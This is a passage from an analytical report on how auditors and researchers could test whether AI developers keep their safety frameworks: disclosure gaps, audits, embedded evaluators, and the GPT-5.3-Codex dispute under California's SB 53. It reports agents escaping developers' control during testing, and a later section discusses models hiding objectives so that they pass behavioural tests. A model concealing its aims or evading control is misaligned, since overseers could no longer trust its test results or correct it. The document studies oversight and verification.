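The suit also contains a rough comparison of what a developer discloses with and without legal pressure. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and a developer has little reason to publish every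 trivial one. To interpret the gap, someone would have to rate how serious each incident was without knowing whether it had been disclosed, then compare the two groups. If the undisclosed incidents were just as serious, the developer was probably managing its reputation.

### After a rival's launch

Competition puts pressure on a developer on dates it doesn't control. Suppose a developer releases 12 models in three years, four of them within a month of a rival's launch, and gives exactly those four its shortest safety tests. If rivals' launches made no difference and testing times had no trend, that pattern would have a 1 in 495 chance of occurring. With only six releases, two of them near a rival's launch, the chance would be 1 in 15, which is too high to be strong evidence.

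A conscientious developer might also test less after some rival launches. If a rival has already released a model that helps hackers, a second such model adds less danger, and some frameworks now allow for this. The researcher should therefore look at rivals' launches of well-protected models, which increase competition without reducing the danger that the developer's own model would add. A developer that cut its testing after those launches would be responding to competition.

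Launch dates are public but testing schedules generally are not, so a board safety committee or an outside evaluator with access would have to keep the record. A developer that knew about the record could keep the number of testing days constant and do less testing each day. The record should therefore include which tests the developer ran, how many hours staff spent on them and which problems remained at release.

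Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. If Congress did so, researchers could run a withdrawal test by comparing developers' conduct before and after the override, provided that someone had recorded the earlier conduct. A developer that continued to publish its test results would look more committed than one that stopped within months, though it might continue because large customers asked for the results.

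### Harms that earn no marks

Developers can work on the indicators in a published safety index, so researchers would learn more about motive from harms that no index measures. For example, they could compare how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in English and in a language with few paying customers and no published test. They could do this through ordinary user accounts, without the developer's permission.

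A large gap in safety between English and other languages would suggest that the developer protects people mainly where failures are expensive or embarrassing, although a lack of staff who speak those languages might also explain it. A small gap would be evidence of commitment only if narrowing it took separate work, because safety training in English may carry over to other languages by itself.

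How a developer repairs flaws may reveal more than the original gap. Researchers who found 40 such flaws could report them all to the developer, publish a random 20 and keep the other 20 private. A developer that fixed the published flaws in a week and the private ones in six months would be responding to publicity. The flaws would have to be mild enough that publishing them wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

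Researchers should choose the harms they study at random and change them often, because developers who learned which harms were under study could concentrate on those. Researchers should also count dangerous answers instead of policies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that carry out risk management activities as an end in themselves, whether or not these reduce risk.

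### How long a threshold delays a release

A safety framework is most expensive to follow when a model crosses a danger threshold and the developer has to delay release until its safeguards are ready. Outsiders can't easily measure this delay, because a model may also be late because it is unfinished. A developer could help by giving an auditor its planned release date in a sealed record before it begins safety tests. Suppose its models usually come out 20 days after the sealed date, and those that cross a threshold come out 50 days after it. Crossing a threshold then adds about 30 days of delay, which costs $150 million if each day is worth $5 million.

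If a developer accepted this delay while rivals were close behind and no recent incident was in the news, that would be good evidence of internalised compliance. The evidence would be much weaker if its models crossed thresholds only after it had built the safeguards. A series of results just below a threshold would give the auditor reason to repeat the tests.

A developer could game this check by sealing an early date that nobody intends to meet, so that every delay looks like caution. The auditor could compare the sealed date with the developer's bookings for computing power and advertising. Managers who expected to launch on the sealed date would probably have paid for both.

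### Reviews, audits and evaluators

Most of these checks require access that outsiders don't normally have. One way to get it is a third-party compliance review, in which an independent body assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out how such reviews could work. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had by then committed to commissioning them.

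Reviews with the same name can differ greatly. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the developer announces that a review has taken place but doesn't delay any release until the result is known. A purely strategic developer could easily pass that review. In their most thorough version, accountants work with specialists who also examine internal reports, monitoring systems and code. The developer publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

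Even the thorough version of the review takes place every 12 months. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. This effect helps if the aim is better conduct, but it makes a yearly review on a known date a poor observation test. Reviewers could compensate by sampling past dates at random. Homewood and colleagues also propose interviewing staff, who may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, or may censor themselves.

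A developer may have legitimate security reasons for refusing to admit reviewers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Refusal would be more suspicious if the developer rejected even on-site inspection under the reviewer controls that banks and cloud companies already use.

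Compliance reviews don't assess whether the framework is any good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would also do this, by assessing a company against industry best practice and the law as well as its own policies. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use. They would combine regular deep assessments with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

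One proposal for auditing AI developers defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which relies less on the company's own statements, is recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, an auditor may be able to say that a developer appears to comply, but can't rule out that the developer staged what the auditor saw.

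How auditors are paid also matters, as it did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain from more auditing. That is a reason to want evidence from pilots, though it doesn't make their case wrong.

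Evaluators who work inside a company could keep daily records that a visiting auditor would miss. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The value of this arrangement depends on which systems the evaluators can see, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish without permission. Embedded evaluators should also be able to verify repairs, which METR and Redwood Research had not yet done at OpenAI.

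Embedded evaluators would also exert constant pressure, so good conduct around them would reveal little about motive. A company could place them with randomly chosen teams each month while keeping the same logs for every team. If the teams without an evaluator became careless, the developer's compliance would depend at least partly on being watched.

### A list of every change

Developers can also weaken the promises that auditors judge them against. Zhu found that developers often fail to describe such changes clearly, and proposes that the law require them to list each one. California already makes large developers publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days of any material modification, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send updates to the EU's AI Office. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a framework changed but doesn't list the changes.

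Anthropic already comes closest to doing this, having published a marked-up copy with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the markings covered all five material changes to the policy's 61 commitments. Readers could not have clearly identified two of those changes from Anthropic's other accounts alone. Even with a marked-up copy, readers must still work out which edits matter and whether they weaken any commitments.

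The document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's law is harder to check. It lists the changes for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't compare the versions themselves. A duty to list changes should include a duty to keep the old versions available.

With a dated list of changes to a developer's commitments, researchers could check whether the developer weakened one just after a worrying test result or a rival's launch, although the list would not show why. A developer might try to hide an important change among 200 trivial ones, so the list should state whether each change strengthens or weakens a commitment.

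### What testing a model cannot establish

Some of developers' promises would be hard to check even if they cooperated fully. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Developers mostly offer tests of the model's behaviour. But a model that hides an objective behaves the same during testing as one that has none, so the tests cannot tell them apart.

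If a model with a hidden objective would certainly pass a developer's tests, passing any number of them doesn't change the odds that a model has such an objective. A firm's clean record has the same limitation. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are good evidence for narrower claims, such as that a model has a particular ability.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest adding evidence from inside the model. In one experiment they cite, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Even those error rates could be a problem where deception is rare. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the classifier would detect at least 95 but also wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. Independent evaluators also don't usually have access to a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu think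 such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter alone.

A study of developers' motives therefore has to separate whether a developer followed its testing procedure from whether its model is safe. An auditor can establish that the developer ran the promised tests on the promised dates and waited for the results, but this doesn't establish that the model is safe. Outsiders can hold a developer to much more if it promises a specific procedure than if it promises a model without hidden objectives, even though promising a procedure may look less ambitious.

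### From promises to legal duties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The frameworks must explain how the developer will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

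New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have to maintain a framework too. Gallagher criticises these three regimes for leaving developers to write their own rules and providing no independent way to verify that developers follow them. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028, which could supply some of that verification.

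The policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but objects to companies doing so. Her model is American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees an expert non-profit that writes the rules.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

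In the earliest public dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. SB 53 had made the framework binding, so such a release would have broken the law as well as OpenAI's own commitment.

OpenAI defended itself in the safety report it published with the model, saying it had "recently realized" that its wording could suggest that any internal use of a model with high cyber capability required the safeguards. It promised to make clearer that the safeguards also depended on the model's ability to work independently over long periods. It told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

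OpenAI's defence depends on the model lacking that independence. The company admitted it had no robust way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. In one section of its safety report, OpenAI says it has no evidence of the necessary long-range autonomy, but in another it says the model's performance in hacking exercises suggests improved long-range autonomy. American government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours, but it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of long, multi-stage attacks.

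OpenAI was already monitoring the model's internal use and thought the results suggested a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not satisfy the full safeguard requirement. So the disagreement was about whether the requirement applied.

A drafting mistake and a convenient reinterpretation would both produce this record. Documents written before OpenAI had the model's test results could distinguish them. OpenAI's explanation would be believable if the staff who drafted the framework had discussed the condition about independence, but not if managers had planned to apply the safeguards and changed course when that threatened to delay the release.

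The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation appears to have followed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, this time after the attack on Hugging Face. California's November lawsuit centres on the July attack and is not a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta brought it under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

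### When obeying the law says less about motive

When the law penalises developers for breaking their commitments, more of them may comply, but their compliance is weaker evidence that they have other reasons to, especially if the expected penalty is large. If following a framework means delaying a release at a cost of $150 million, even a certain fine of $1 million will hardly affect the decision, so a developer that waits must have some other reason.

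Other laws can put far more pressure on developers. The suit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but it also asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A calculating developer might well delay a release to avoid such orders.

Developers may respond to the law by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor who checked only the legal document would probably find that Anthropic complied.

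OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and a newer Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. In the newer one, OpenAI commits to rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. In September, Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, described a Midas Project complaint that OpenAI had published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

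A developer that cares about safety may still promise little in its legal document. It may worry that one missed deadline will put it in breach of the law, and its lawyers may advise it to promise only what it is certain to deliver. Its conduct under the voluntary document is more informative. Researchers could pick pairs of similar promises, one from each document, and compare how often the developer keeps them. If it met its legal deadlines but regularly missed equally demanding voluntary ones, the law would probably explain most of its compliance.
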